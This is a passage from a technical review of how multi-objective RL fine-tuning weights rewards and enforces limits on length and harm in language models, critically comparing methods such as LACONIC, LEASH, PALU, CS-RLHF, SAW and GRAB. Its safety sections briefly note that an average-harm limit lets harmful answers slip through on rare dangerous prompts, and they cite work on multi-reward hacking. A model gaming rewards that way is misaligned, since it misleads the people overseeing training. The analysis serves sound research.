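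They also put a ceiling on the multiplier, because if it rose too far, a short wrong answer would outscore a long right one. With a budget of 1,000 and a cap of 4,000, the longest answers exceed the budget by 3 times its size, so the ceiling must be below one third.

To see what the adaptation contributed, Liu and colleagues trained the same model with a budget of 1,000 tokens and held the multiplier fixed at three values:

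| Multiplier | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The adaptive run dominates the runs with fixed multipliers of 0.001 and 0.01. The run at 0.05 gave slightly shorter answers but was 5.5 points less accurate. This is a sizeable advantage for the adaptive run, but three values spread over a factor of 50 are a thin search, with none between 0.01 and 0.05, where the lengths change most. The natural comparison would be a fixed multiplier at the value the adaptive run settled on. Strangely, a multiplier of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and hardly shortened the answers, though differences of that size may be chance.

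The adaptive method has its own settings, but its results don't seem very sensitive to them. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Those lengths are over the budget because the limit applied to the training prompts, and the test allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

### A constant penalty for comparison

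*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same scheme. It gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, subtracts the length penalty, and clips the total to the range from −1 to +1. A wrong answer already has the minimum reward, so the penalty affects only correct answers. This makes the scheme similar to NVIDIA's conditioned length reward.

They trained each model twice, once with an adaptive multiplier and once with the multiplier fixed at its starting value (0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger). The mathematics columns show average scores on four competition benchmarks. The general columns show average scores on two tests of wider knowledge that were not part of training.

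| Model and target length | Multiplier | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens | General accuracy | General tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 33.1% | 15,727 | 18.0% | 8,521 |
| 1.5B, 4,000 | Constant | 31.5% | 6,635 | 20.8% | 3,499 |
| 1.5B, 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 | 21.2% | 3,064 |
| 4B | Before training | 75.5% | 19,553 | 69.9% | 6,912 |
| 4B, 12,000 | Constant | 73.5% | 15,953 | 71.2% | 5,742 |
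| 4B, 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 | 70.4% | 5,541 |
| 4B, 8,000 | Constant | 69.9% | 12,072 | 67.5% | 4,910 |
| 4B, 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 | 69.3% | 4,854 |

On mathematics, adapting the multiplier gave shorter and more accurate answers at the first two targets. At 8,000 tokens, the two runs were practically the same, with the constant penalty slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks. On the general tests, the constant penalty was more accurate at 12,000 tokens. The text of *LEASH* attributes that run's 1.3-point gain to the adaptive method, but the results table lists it under the constant one. Each adaptive run was compared with only one constant penalty, which was a first guess that nobody had tuned.

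### Turning the limit around

A designer might care more about keeping accuracy than about reaching a particular length. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) put the limit on accuracy and minimise length. Their method, PALU, gives each training question its own token budget and cuts off any answer that reaches it.

The PALU paper derives the usual multiplier update but does not use it, because it would need carefully tuned step sizes and more training than is practical. Instead, if the model solved a question at least 80% of the time in the previous round, PALU shortens that question's token budget. Otherwise it resets the budget to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. With eight attempts per question, a cut requires at least seven correct answers.

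The size of the cut depends on how much the lengths of correct answers vary. In the main experiment, the cut is the gap between the longest correct answer and the median one. If the longest took 6,000 tokens and the median 3,500, the budget falls by 2,500. When all the correct answers are nearly the same length, a sizable cut could ruin them, but the rule makes only a tiny one.

On five benchmarks, PALU raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut its answers from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. No other method in the comparison was as accurate on average. Some of the gain in accuracy surely comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, which the model would have received under any length rule. The limit applied only to the training questions, and accuracy on one of the five benchmarks fell by 1.8 points.

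Gao and colleagues also show how a fixed target can fail. They trained on a mixture of mathematics, logic and science questions and gave two competing methods a length target of 8,000 tokens. The small model's science answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the target had almost no effect on them. This result counts against fixed length limits as much as against fixed weights.

### Swings and delays

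The multiplier update has a well-known weakness, and the two-response example reproduces it. Suppose there is no KL penalty, the step size is 0.15, and the policy reaches its optimum after every update. At first the multiplier is 0 and the model always gives A. Harm is 3 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.45. When the model switches to B, harm is 1 under the limit and the multiplier falls by 0.15. The values are

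$$0,\ 0.45,\ 0.90,\ 1.35,\ 1.20,\ 1.05,\ 0.90,\ 1.35,\ \dots$$

From the third value on, the model repeatedly gives A for one round and B for the next three, so across rounds it gives A exactly a quarter of the time. But a company releases the model from a single round, and that model's average harm is either 4 or 0. Smaller steps keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the model still switches between always giving A and always giving B.

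A KL penalty can stop the swings because it makes harm fall smoothly as the multiplier rises. In the example, the multiplier settles if the step size is below about $2\beta/3$. A step size of 0.15 is small enough for $\beta = 1$ but too large for $\beta = 0.1$, where the limit is about 0.067. Liu and colleagues' convergence proof for *LACONIC* similarly requires a smaller step when average length reacts more sharply to the multiplier.

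In real training, the policy takes many steps to respond to a new multiplier. In the *LEASH* run with a 4,000-token target, the multiplier rose for about 150 steps and then fell, reaching nearly zero around step 450. By the end, answers to the training prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With the penalty nearly gone, answers would grow again only if extra length made more of them correct, and in this run they stayed short.

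Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the swings with predictive updates. In their implementation, the multiplier responds to twice the current violation minus the previous one. If harm was 0.8 over the limit and is now 0.5 over, the update uses $2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the multiplier starts to rise more slowly before harm has fallen to the limit.

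They prove that with updates of this type the final policy, not just the average over rounds, converges to the best policy within the limit. They assume that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. For neural networks, the policy is guaranteed to end up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

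The demonstration also uses two responses, with a limit of 30% on the more helpful one. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method kept oscillating and the look-ahead method converged. But near the solution, ordinary simultaneous updates of the policy and the multiplier also converge if both step sizes are below about 0.24.

The test on a 7-billion-parameter language model was also set up in a way that favors the look-ahead method, because Li, Ju and Shroff chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The look-ahead method met the safety limit with competitive helpfulness, while the ordinary method became less safe. This is good evidence that looking ahead makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it doesn't show that the ordinary method fails with sensible ones. The program also used PPO and looked ahead only on the multiplier, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

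### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would drop the moving multiplier altogether. They object that its guarantees hold only for an average over training rounds, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model to obtain such a policy. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$H(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(C(\pi) - d,\ 0\big)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

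In the two-response example, there is no penalty while A's share is below a quarter, so giving A more often raises the total. Above a quarter, each extra bit of A adds 4 for helpfulness and subtracts $4\lambda$ for harm, which is a net loss for any $\lambda$ above 1. The best policy therefore gives A exactly a quarter of the time, whether $\lambda$ is 1.1, 2 or 100. With the KL penalty and the 50/50 reference model, the same is true for any $\lambda$ above 1.27 or 1.03, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The designer only has to choose a $\lambda$ safely above the threshold.

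If no two policies differ in average helpfulness by more than $M$, a penalty coefficient of $M/\varepsilon$ guarantees that the best policy's average harm is at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit. This is because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment and don't calculate this bound.

Although $\lambda$ is fixed, the weight on harm changes during training. The program applies the full $\lambda$ when the measured average harm is over the limit and no weight when it is under, much like the switch in PALU. A very large $\lambda$ is safe in the formula, but in training it causes a large, abrupt correction each time a batch crosses the limit. The maximum must apply to the *average* harm. If the program instead penalizes each response for its own excess, as *LACONIC* and *LEASH* do, A has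 an excess of 3 and is worth $10 - 3\lambda$. The best policy is then again all A or all B, and it changes from one to the other at $\lambda = 4/3$.

On 1,172 prompts, human judges found CS-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. The judges also found CS-RLHF's responses more helpful, by 602 to 503. But CS-RLHF also replaced the cost model, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the fixed penalty and how much from the better measurement of harm.

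Changing the cost model may well have mattered more. Of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, Safe RLHF's own cost model rated only 94 as safe, while the new one rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those. The old model often scored responses on their wording rather than their meaning. For example, it rated a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe. When the cost model is this inaccurate, a training method can enforce its limit perfectly and still teach the language model to avoid the wrong things.

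### What a limit on the average allows

The policy that meets the limit in the example gives a response with harm 4 a quarter of the time. Each of those responses has four times the harm the limit allows, but the harmless responses bring the average down to the limit. Designers often want an average limit for length. With a budget of 1,000, the *LACONIC* model used 1,049 tokens on an ordinary mathematics benchmark and 2,665 on a harder competition, and Liu and colleagues chose an average limit so that hard problems could take more. An average limit is less suitable for harm, because each user reads only their own answers.

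A limit on average harm can also hide harmful responses when few prompts are dangerous. If 5% of prompts are dangerous and the model answers each of them with a response of harm 4, while its other responses have harm 0, average harm is 0.2. The model is well within a limit of 1 even though it never refuses. CS-RLHF has the same problem because its limit is also on an average over responses. Pandit and colleagues say they considered a limit on every response too brittle to train with.

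One partial remedy is to count bad responses instead of averaging their scores. The designer gives each response a cost of 1 if its harm is above 1 and 0 otherwise, and limits the average cost over dangerous prompts alone to 0.01. The model in the example could then give A on at most 1% of those prompts. If that is still too often, the designer needs a rule that acts on each response, such as a gate.

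Somebody must also choose the limit. A token budget can be based on a computing bill, but a harm score from a neural network has no natural unit, so a limit of 1 may mean little to the people who approve it. With a limit, the model also has no incentive to do better than required. Once average harm is below 1, the model gains nothing by lowering it to 0.5, even if it would lose very little reward by doing so.

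If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising throughout training, and helpfulness has less and less influence. A ceiling on the multiplier prevents this but lets the model break the limit. In *LEASH*, the choice of limit mattered more than the method of enforcing it. Lowering the larger model's target from 12,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced the adaptive method's mathematics accuracy by 4.5 points, while replacing the constant penalty with an adaptive one raised accuracy by 1.1 points at 12,000 tokens and 0.2 at 8,000.

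## Adjusting weights according to how training is going

A Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit, which designers can't always specify. Several newer methods need no limit and instead adjust the weights using measurements of training, such as how much a score still varies or how far it is from its maximum. They usually do this because models learn some objectives faster than others. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one objective at a time, its answers reached their shortest length by about step 165, but its clarity score peaked only after step 240. With fixed weights, training keeps pushing for shorter answers after there is little left to gain.

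### A bonus for enlarging the Pareto front

The first of Lu and colleagues' two methods keeps the designer's weights. After each update, the program tests the new checkpoint (the model as it stands at that point) and works out how much it adds to the hypervolume, which with three objectives is the volume under the Pareto front of all checkpoints so far. If the volume grows by $\Delta$, the program multiplies every reward in the next batch by

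$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta).$$

The factor is 0.5 after a checkpoint that adds nothing, about 0.65 after one that adds 0.1, and never more than 2.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this factor scales all the objectives alike, so it can't change their relative weights. It works more like a learning rate, making steps larger after a checkpoint that improved the front. Under GRPO it should have no effect, because the normalisation cancels it.

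Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with three yes-or-no rewards: a correct answer, a length below the average of earlier answers, and clarity, which a program checked by looking for words like "first" and "second". They compared three fixed sets of weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity: 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the accuracy setting, equal weights in the balanced setting, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 in the efficiency setting. They ran each setting with GRPO and with two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. Each cell below shows accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on the run's Pareto front.

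| Algorithm and setting | Fixed weights | Fixed weights with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 83.2% / 701 / 96.2% | 85.0% / 619 / 97.0% |
| GRPO, balanced | 83.2% / 687 / 93.5% | 82.5% / 683 / 95.5% |
| GRPO, efficiency | 83.7% / 650 / 97.0% | 84.0% / 731 / 96.7% |
| REINFORCE, accuracy | 78.9% / 837 / 97.7% | 80.5% / 827 / 98.8% |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 79.8% / 872 / 99.4% | 78.8% / 837 / 97.8% |
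| REINFORCE, efficiency | 77.8% / 676 / 98.5% | 79.0% / 618 / 100% |
| RLOO, accuracy | 82.7% / 677 / 96.5% | 82.9% / 813 / 94.0% |
| RLOO, balanced | 82.0% / 720 / 94.0% | 82.3% / 639 / 95.5% |
| RLOO, efficiency | 83.0% / 565 / 96.7% | 84.3% / 700 / 98.0% |

The bonus run is better on all three measures in four of the nine pairs. In the other five, each run wins on something.

The GRPO rows are useful in another way. If the bonus really cancels there, they show how far apart two runs of the same method can land: up to 1.8 points of accuracy, 82 tokens and 2 points of clarity. Only three gaps in the other six rows are larger, all with RLOO, and all three go against the bonus. (For REINFORCE, where results varied a lot between runs, the table reports the fastest of three runs for each method.)

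### Weights that follow the gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method does change the weights, and it takes no preferences from the designer. All the weights start equal. At each step the program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective, meaning the direction in the model's parameters that would raise that objective fastest. It then scores each objective by how well its gradient agrees with the sum of all of them, and updates the weights:

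$$I_i = g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ damps the changes. Finally the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy, (0.8, 0.2) for clarity and (−0.2, 0.5) for brevity. Their sum is (1.6, 0.7), and the dot product of each gradient with this sum gives scores of 1.60, 1.42 and 0.03. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one update changes the weights from a third each to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others. In the actual training run, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy.

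The derived weights are those that most increase the unweighted sum of the objectives at the next step. But for a step of a given length, following the gradient of that sum increases it fastest, and equal fixed weights already do this. Any advantage from adjusting the weights must therefore come from taking longer steps or from the path that training follows over many steps.

The derivation also assumes that the gradients for the separate objectives add up, which would not hold under the usual clipping of large policy changes. Lu and colleagues therefore effectively turned clipping off for both the new method and the fixed weights they compared it with. This choice greatly affects the comparison. The table uses the efficiency setting for the fixed weights, and its last column repeats the results from the first experiment, which used clipping and a constant learning rate.

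| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Fixed, no clipping | Fixed, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% | 83.5% / 842 / 95.0% | 83.7% / 650 / 97.0% |
| REINFORCE | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% | 75.5% / 1,361 / 82.5% | 77.8% / 676 / 98.5% |
| RLOO | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% | 83.0% / 824 / 94.0% | 83.0% / 565 / 96.7% |

The gradient method did well without clipping. With REINFORCE, it beat all three fixed settings on every measure. With GRPO, it matched the accuracy of the most accurate fixed run and gave shorter, clearer answers. With RLOO, it was one point less accurate than the efficiency setting but better on the other two measures.

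Fixed weights with clipping are a much stronger baseline. With GRPO, the two methods perform almost the same. With RLOO, fixed weights produce more accurate and shorter responses, though slightly less clear ones. With REINFORCE, the gradient method is still more accurate, but the balanced setting from the first experiment comes within 0.4 points of its accuracy and uses 330 fewer tokens. Much of the gradient method's apparent gain may just recover what the fixed runs lost under the changed training conditions.

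The gradient method reached its Pareto front in 6 fewer steps on average, out of about 70, but each step takes longer because it computes separate gradients. Training took 24 hours on average, compared with 14 for the bonus method. When He and colleagues tried the gradient method with two rewards, each GRPO step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as usual.

Lu and colleagues report better trade-offs on two more datasets and with models from the DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama 3 families. But with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and both methods brought only limited gains. Designers most need help with a trade-off in cases like these. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, training for accuracy alone and for clarity alone had produced very similar models, so those two objectives conflicted little.

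### Weighting a reward by how much it varies

*SAW* uses a much cheaper signal, the *coefficient of variation*, which is a reward's standard deviation over the training batch divided by its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

He and colleagues illustrate the problem it addresses with four responses and two rewards. The model has almost mastered one reward and is only starting to earn the other. These scores fit the figures in their example:

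| Response | Mastered reward | New reward | Equal weights: total | Equal weights: advantage | SAW: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Response 1 is the only one to earn anything on the new reward. With equal weights, its 0.03 lead over the group average on that reward is cancelled by a 0.03 shortfall on the other, so it contributes nothing to training. Only response 2 is encouraged, for a tiny difference on a reward that every response nearly maxes out. The coefficient of variation is 1.73 for the new reward and 0.022 for the other (using standard deviations that divide by the number of responses), so SAW puts about 99% of the weight on the new reward and response 1 gets by far the highest combined score. GDPO has the same problem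 for a different reason, because its normalisation scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. With GDPO, SAW applies its weights after this normalisation.

The gains in practice are small. On the function-calling benchmark that NVIDIA also used, in a newer version, overall accuracy was:

| Model and base method | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
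| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW scores higher than equal weights in every row, by 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each figure averages four evaluations, which doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, as scored by the same judge model that supplied the training rewards. SAW's clearest advantage over the gradient method is that it adds less than 3% to the time per step.

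He and colleagues describe the leftover variation in a mastered reward as noise, but a low coefficient of variation doesn't show that it is. For a yes-or-no reward that a fraction $p$ of responses earn, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.1 when 99% pass, 1 when half do and 3 when a tenth do. So for rewards of this kind, SAW gives more weight to those the model earns less often. If the reward is for safety, the 1% of responses that fail may matter most.

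A reward can also vary a lot without offering anything to learn. A faulty judge that passes half of all responses at random has a coefficient of 1 throughout training. Next to a reward that 99% of responses earn, it would get 91% of the weight. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. When half the responses pass, scoring failure 1 and success 2, instead of 0 and 1, cuts it from 1 to 0.33, although adding a constant to a reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects any reward that can be negative because the program has to shift it before calculating the coefficient.

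### Targets and room for improvement

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, ask the designer for a target score on each reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two responses by writing out a discussion among several imagined judges. It had separate rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. Every five steps, the program takes the gap $\delta$ between a reward's target and its current average and computes

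$$\tilde w = \begin{cases} w\,(1+0.5\,\delta) & \text{if the reward is below its target},\\ w\,(1+0.1\,\delta) & \text{if it is at or above it.}\end{cases}$$

It clips $\tilde w$ to between 3 and 10 for the verdict and between 1 and 4 for the others, then sets the new weight to $0.3w + 0.7\tilde w$.

If the verdict reward has a weight of 5, a target of 0.95 and an average of 0.75, then $\tilde w = 5.5$ and the new weight is 5.35. If the gap stayed that wide, the weight would reach its ceiling of 10 after about 50 steps. Weights fall much more slowly. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and a maximum of 1, so even a perfect score lowers its weight by only 0.07% per update, and halving the weight would take about 5,000 steps. The paper describes the rule as reducing the weights of rewards that the model has mastered, but with these settings it mostly raises the weights of rewards that are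 below their targets.

The adaptive weights added 1.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy on two benchmarks, with both GRPO and GDPO. These gains are much larger than SAW's. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the weights, since a run with the verdict's weight fixed at its maximum from the start might have done as well.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, need no targets, because every score in their adaptive rule runs from 0 to 1. They trained models to find the best move in a chess position and to back it up with claims that a program can check, such as whether a move gives check, how likely it is to win and how play would continue. There are seven of these subtasks. If $m_k$ is a running average of the score on subtask $k$, then $1-m_k$ is its room for improvement, and the weights are proportional to

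$$e^{(1-m_k)/T},$$

where a lower temperature $T$ spreads them further apart. The program then raises any weight below 0.05 to that floor and rescales them all, so that training never neglects a subtask completely.

Every weight started at 0.14. The models soon learned to recognise checks, and within 20 steps that weight was down at the floor. Predicting the engine's continuation was the hardest subtask and had the largest weight, 0.24 by step 300. (The paper lists a temperature of 1, but then no weight could be more than 2.7 times another, so this run must have used a lower one.)

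Compared with fixed weights, the rule reduced the average error in the estimated chance of winning from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points in models that had already been trained on a million positions. With only 10,000 positions, the gains were modest. The continuation score stayed below 0.05 during training, even though it had nearly a quarter of the weight. A low score may mean that a subtask needs more weight, or that the model can't learn it yet. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, a problem that *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges for its own, similar rule.

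### Whose trade-off results

In the tool-calling runs, the reward for correct calls levelled off by about step 30 and the reward for correct format rose more slowly, so SAW moved weight from correctness to format. In Lu and colleagues' runs, the models quickly learned to be brief, and the weight moved to accuracy. Most designers would prefer the second shift, but both rules adjusted the weights based on the order in which the models learned the objectives, with no information about which objective mattered more.

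The most common reply is to multiply the automatic weight by a fixed priority. He and colleagues suggest this for SAW, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* builds it in, multiplying each prescribed weight by the share of the reward's range that the model has yet to earn. Suppose a designer ranks safety first, with a priority of 0.6 against 0.4 for helpfulness, and training goes like this:

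| Step | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Safety: priority × room | Helpfulness: priority × room | Share of weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 16% |

By the third step, one unit of safety is worth only 0.19 units of helpfulness, instead of the 1.5 the designer chose. A response that is 0.10 less safe and 0.03 more helpful than another now earns more reward. To keep safety weighted above helpfulness at this step, the designer would have needed priorities of more than 8 to 1 in favor of safety.

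If safety then deteriorates, its room for improvement grows and its weight recovers, so the rule won't let it collapse. Where it settles can be worked out. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, each update moves the policy along

$$\sum_k w_k\,(1-s_k)\,\nabla s_k = -\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_k w_k\,(1-s_k)^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the average score on objective $k$, $w_k$ is its priority and $\nabla$ is the gradient. So training is reducing a fixed quantity, the weighted sum of squared shortfalls. By that measure, a model with 0.85 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness (0.0625) is better than one with 0.95 and 0.60 (0.0655), while the designer's weighted sum prefers the second by 0.81 to 0.77. Someone who dislikes seeing any objective lag far behind may well want squared shortfalls. But it is a different preference from the one that the priorities seem to state, and a designer should choose it on purpose.

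Lu and colleagues' gradient method also has a built-in trade-off, which is the plain sum of the scores. If a designer doubled the scale of one reward, that objective would count twice as much.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect objectives the model has already met. It also proves that a strong enough adjustment can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative when the response does well on a nearly mastered objective and badly on another.

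Under GRPO, a priority may not hold even if the rule doesn't change it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that, for groups of eight responses, no small weight on a secondary reward is safe at every rate of success on the main reward. When success is rare, the weight cancels out in most groups, which is the same problem that affected Wang's household agents.

Floors help if they are high enough. The chess study's floor of 0.05 keeps a subtask's weight from falling to zero, but it would have changed nothing in the example above, since safety still had 16% of the weight. Keeping safety first would require a floor of more than one half, which would leave the rule less than half of the weight to adjust. *JudgePanel*'s ranges don't quite guarantee the order either, because the verdict's weight can fall to 3 while another reward's rises to 4, though the verdict's weight falls so slowly that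 this is unlikely. *CompoWorld* (2026), which gives more weight to the requirements that a model meets least often, also uses a floor so that every requirement keeps some weight. It notes that a requirement that every response fails contributes nothing to the update, whatever its weight.

With targets, as with limits, the designer at least states how much of each objective is enough. But a multiplier can keep rising until the policy meets its limit, while *JudgePanel*'s weights stop at their ceilings. If the model fell short of every target for long enough, the verdict's weight would rise from 5 to 10 and the weights for discussion and format from 2 to 4. The ratio would be unchanged, so the model would finish with the trade-off it began with.

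Kim and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by applying the rule to only part of the reward. The reward for the chosen move has a constant weight, and the rule shifts weight only among the seven reasoning subtasks, whose combined reward is at most 1. A subtask that the models had mastered could lose most of its weight, and the reward for a good move would stay the same.

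## Testing whether adaptive weights beat fixed ones

People claim that adaptive weights reach outcomes no fixed weights can reach, and that they reach a good outcome in one run where fixed weights would need a search. A comparison with one fixed setting can't establish either claim, because that setting may be a bad choice.

Suppose a team gives accuracy a weight of 1 and tries five fixed weights on brevity, along with one adaptive method:

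| Weight on brevity | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 1,400 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 800 |
| 1.0 | 65% | 500 |
| Adaptive | 80% | 1,200 |

In the full sweep, a fixed weight of 0.3 was more accurate than adaptive weights and used fewer tokens. If the team had tried only a fixed weight of 0.1, it would have reported that adapting the weights raised accuracy by a point and cut token use by a third.

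The second claim might still hold. If each fixed run takes 10 hours and the adaptive run takes 12, a team with 12 hours has time for only one fixed run. If it picks one of the five settings at random, it has a one in five chance of getting 0.3, the only setting that dominates the adaptive run.

A fair comparison therefore needs several things:

1. **A sweep of fixed weights**, with the settings closest together where the outcomes change fastest.
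2. **Equal total computing time.** The total should include the sweep, any extra time the adaptive method takes per step, and the runs spent tuning the adaptive method's own settings.
3. **Equal tuning of everything else.** Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Where the three happened to fall changed the results 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did.
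4. **Several seeds, including new ones for the winner of the sweep.** If five settings are equally good and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the five will look about 0.6 points better than it is.
5. **Every objective, and whole fronts.** When Xin and colleagues changed how much each task counted in the final score, the ranking of the adaptive methods changed too.
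6. **Separate data for choosing and for reporting.** A team that picks its best checkpoint on a test set and then reports that score overstates it.

Comparing the methods at more than one point in training also helps, because a method can save training time without improving the final model. When He and colleagues added SAW to GDPO for tool calling, the format reward rose sooner, but the runs with and without SAW ended at about the same level.

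The tests of adaptive weights described so far meet few of these conditions. SAW was compared mainly with equal weights, Lu and colleagues tried three fixed settings, and *LACONIC* tested three fixed multipliers spanning a factor of 50.

### GRAB and the shortest combination of rewards

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, come closer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and to find when events happen in them. Each response lists the events with their times, reasons about them and then answers. It earns separate rewards for format, the task and length. The length reward is 1 up to 1,596 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 4,096.

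Their method, GRAB (Group-Relative Advantage Balancing), chooses new weights for every group of responses. It first normalises each reward separately within the group, as GDPO does. It then looks for weights $\alpha_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined scores as small as possible. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$ within the group, this means

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_j\sum_k \alpha_j\,\alpha_k\,\rho_{jk}.$$

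Combined scores are larger when the rewards agree, because rewards that disagree partly cancel. Taking the minimum combined score therefore favours a reward that disagrees with the others.

Suppose the format, task and brevity rewards have equal spreads, and format and task have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with brevity. Under equal weights, the combined score has no correlation with brevity, so training doesn't push the model towards shorter answers. The minimum-norm weights are 3/11 on format, 3/11 on task and 5/11 on brevity, which give the combined score a correlation of 0.43 with each reward. In general, minimum-norm weights make the combined score equally correlated with every reward that receives any weight.

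The idea comes from the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest combination of the objectives' gradients. If that combination isn't zero, it is a direction that improves every objective at once. GRAB uses rewards in place of gradients, so finding the weights takes very little compute. With 16 responses per group, it takes one millisecond of a 211-second training step.

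GRAB then applies the weights to the rewards before division by their standard deviations, and rescales the total as GRPO does. The correlations are therefore exactly equal only when the rewards have equal standard deviations.

GRAB's weights, like SAW's, don't depend on which rewards matter. A judge that scored responses at random would get about 43% of the weight if it were combined with two useful rewards that had a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

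When only two rewards vary in a group, the minimum is always at equal weights, so GRAB behaves the same as GRPO with equal weights. It adapts only in groups where format, task and length all vary. In those groups, the weights averaged 0.15 for format, 0.39 for task and 0.46 for length.

### Four fixed settings and a multiplier

Li and colleagues ran their sweep on Charades-TimeLens, a benchmark of short household videos. Accuracy is the percentage of queries for which the predicted and true time intervals overlap by at least half, measured as the time they share divided by the time they cover together. All results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

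| Weights on format, task and length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1 | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9 ± 0.30 | 931 ± 14 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 ± 0.30 | 846 ± 12 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8 | 468 |
| 1, 2 and a Lagrange multiplier | 40.2 | 556 |
| GRAB | 43.4 ± 0.25 | 579 ± 9 |

The choice of fixed weights changed accuracy by 5 points and length by a factor of 2.5. GRAB beat the most accurate fixed setting by 0.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence with three seeds. It also used 38% fewer tokens, far more than noise would explain. Finding that fixed setting took four runs, while GRAB needed one.

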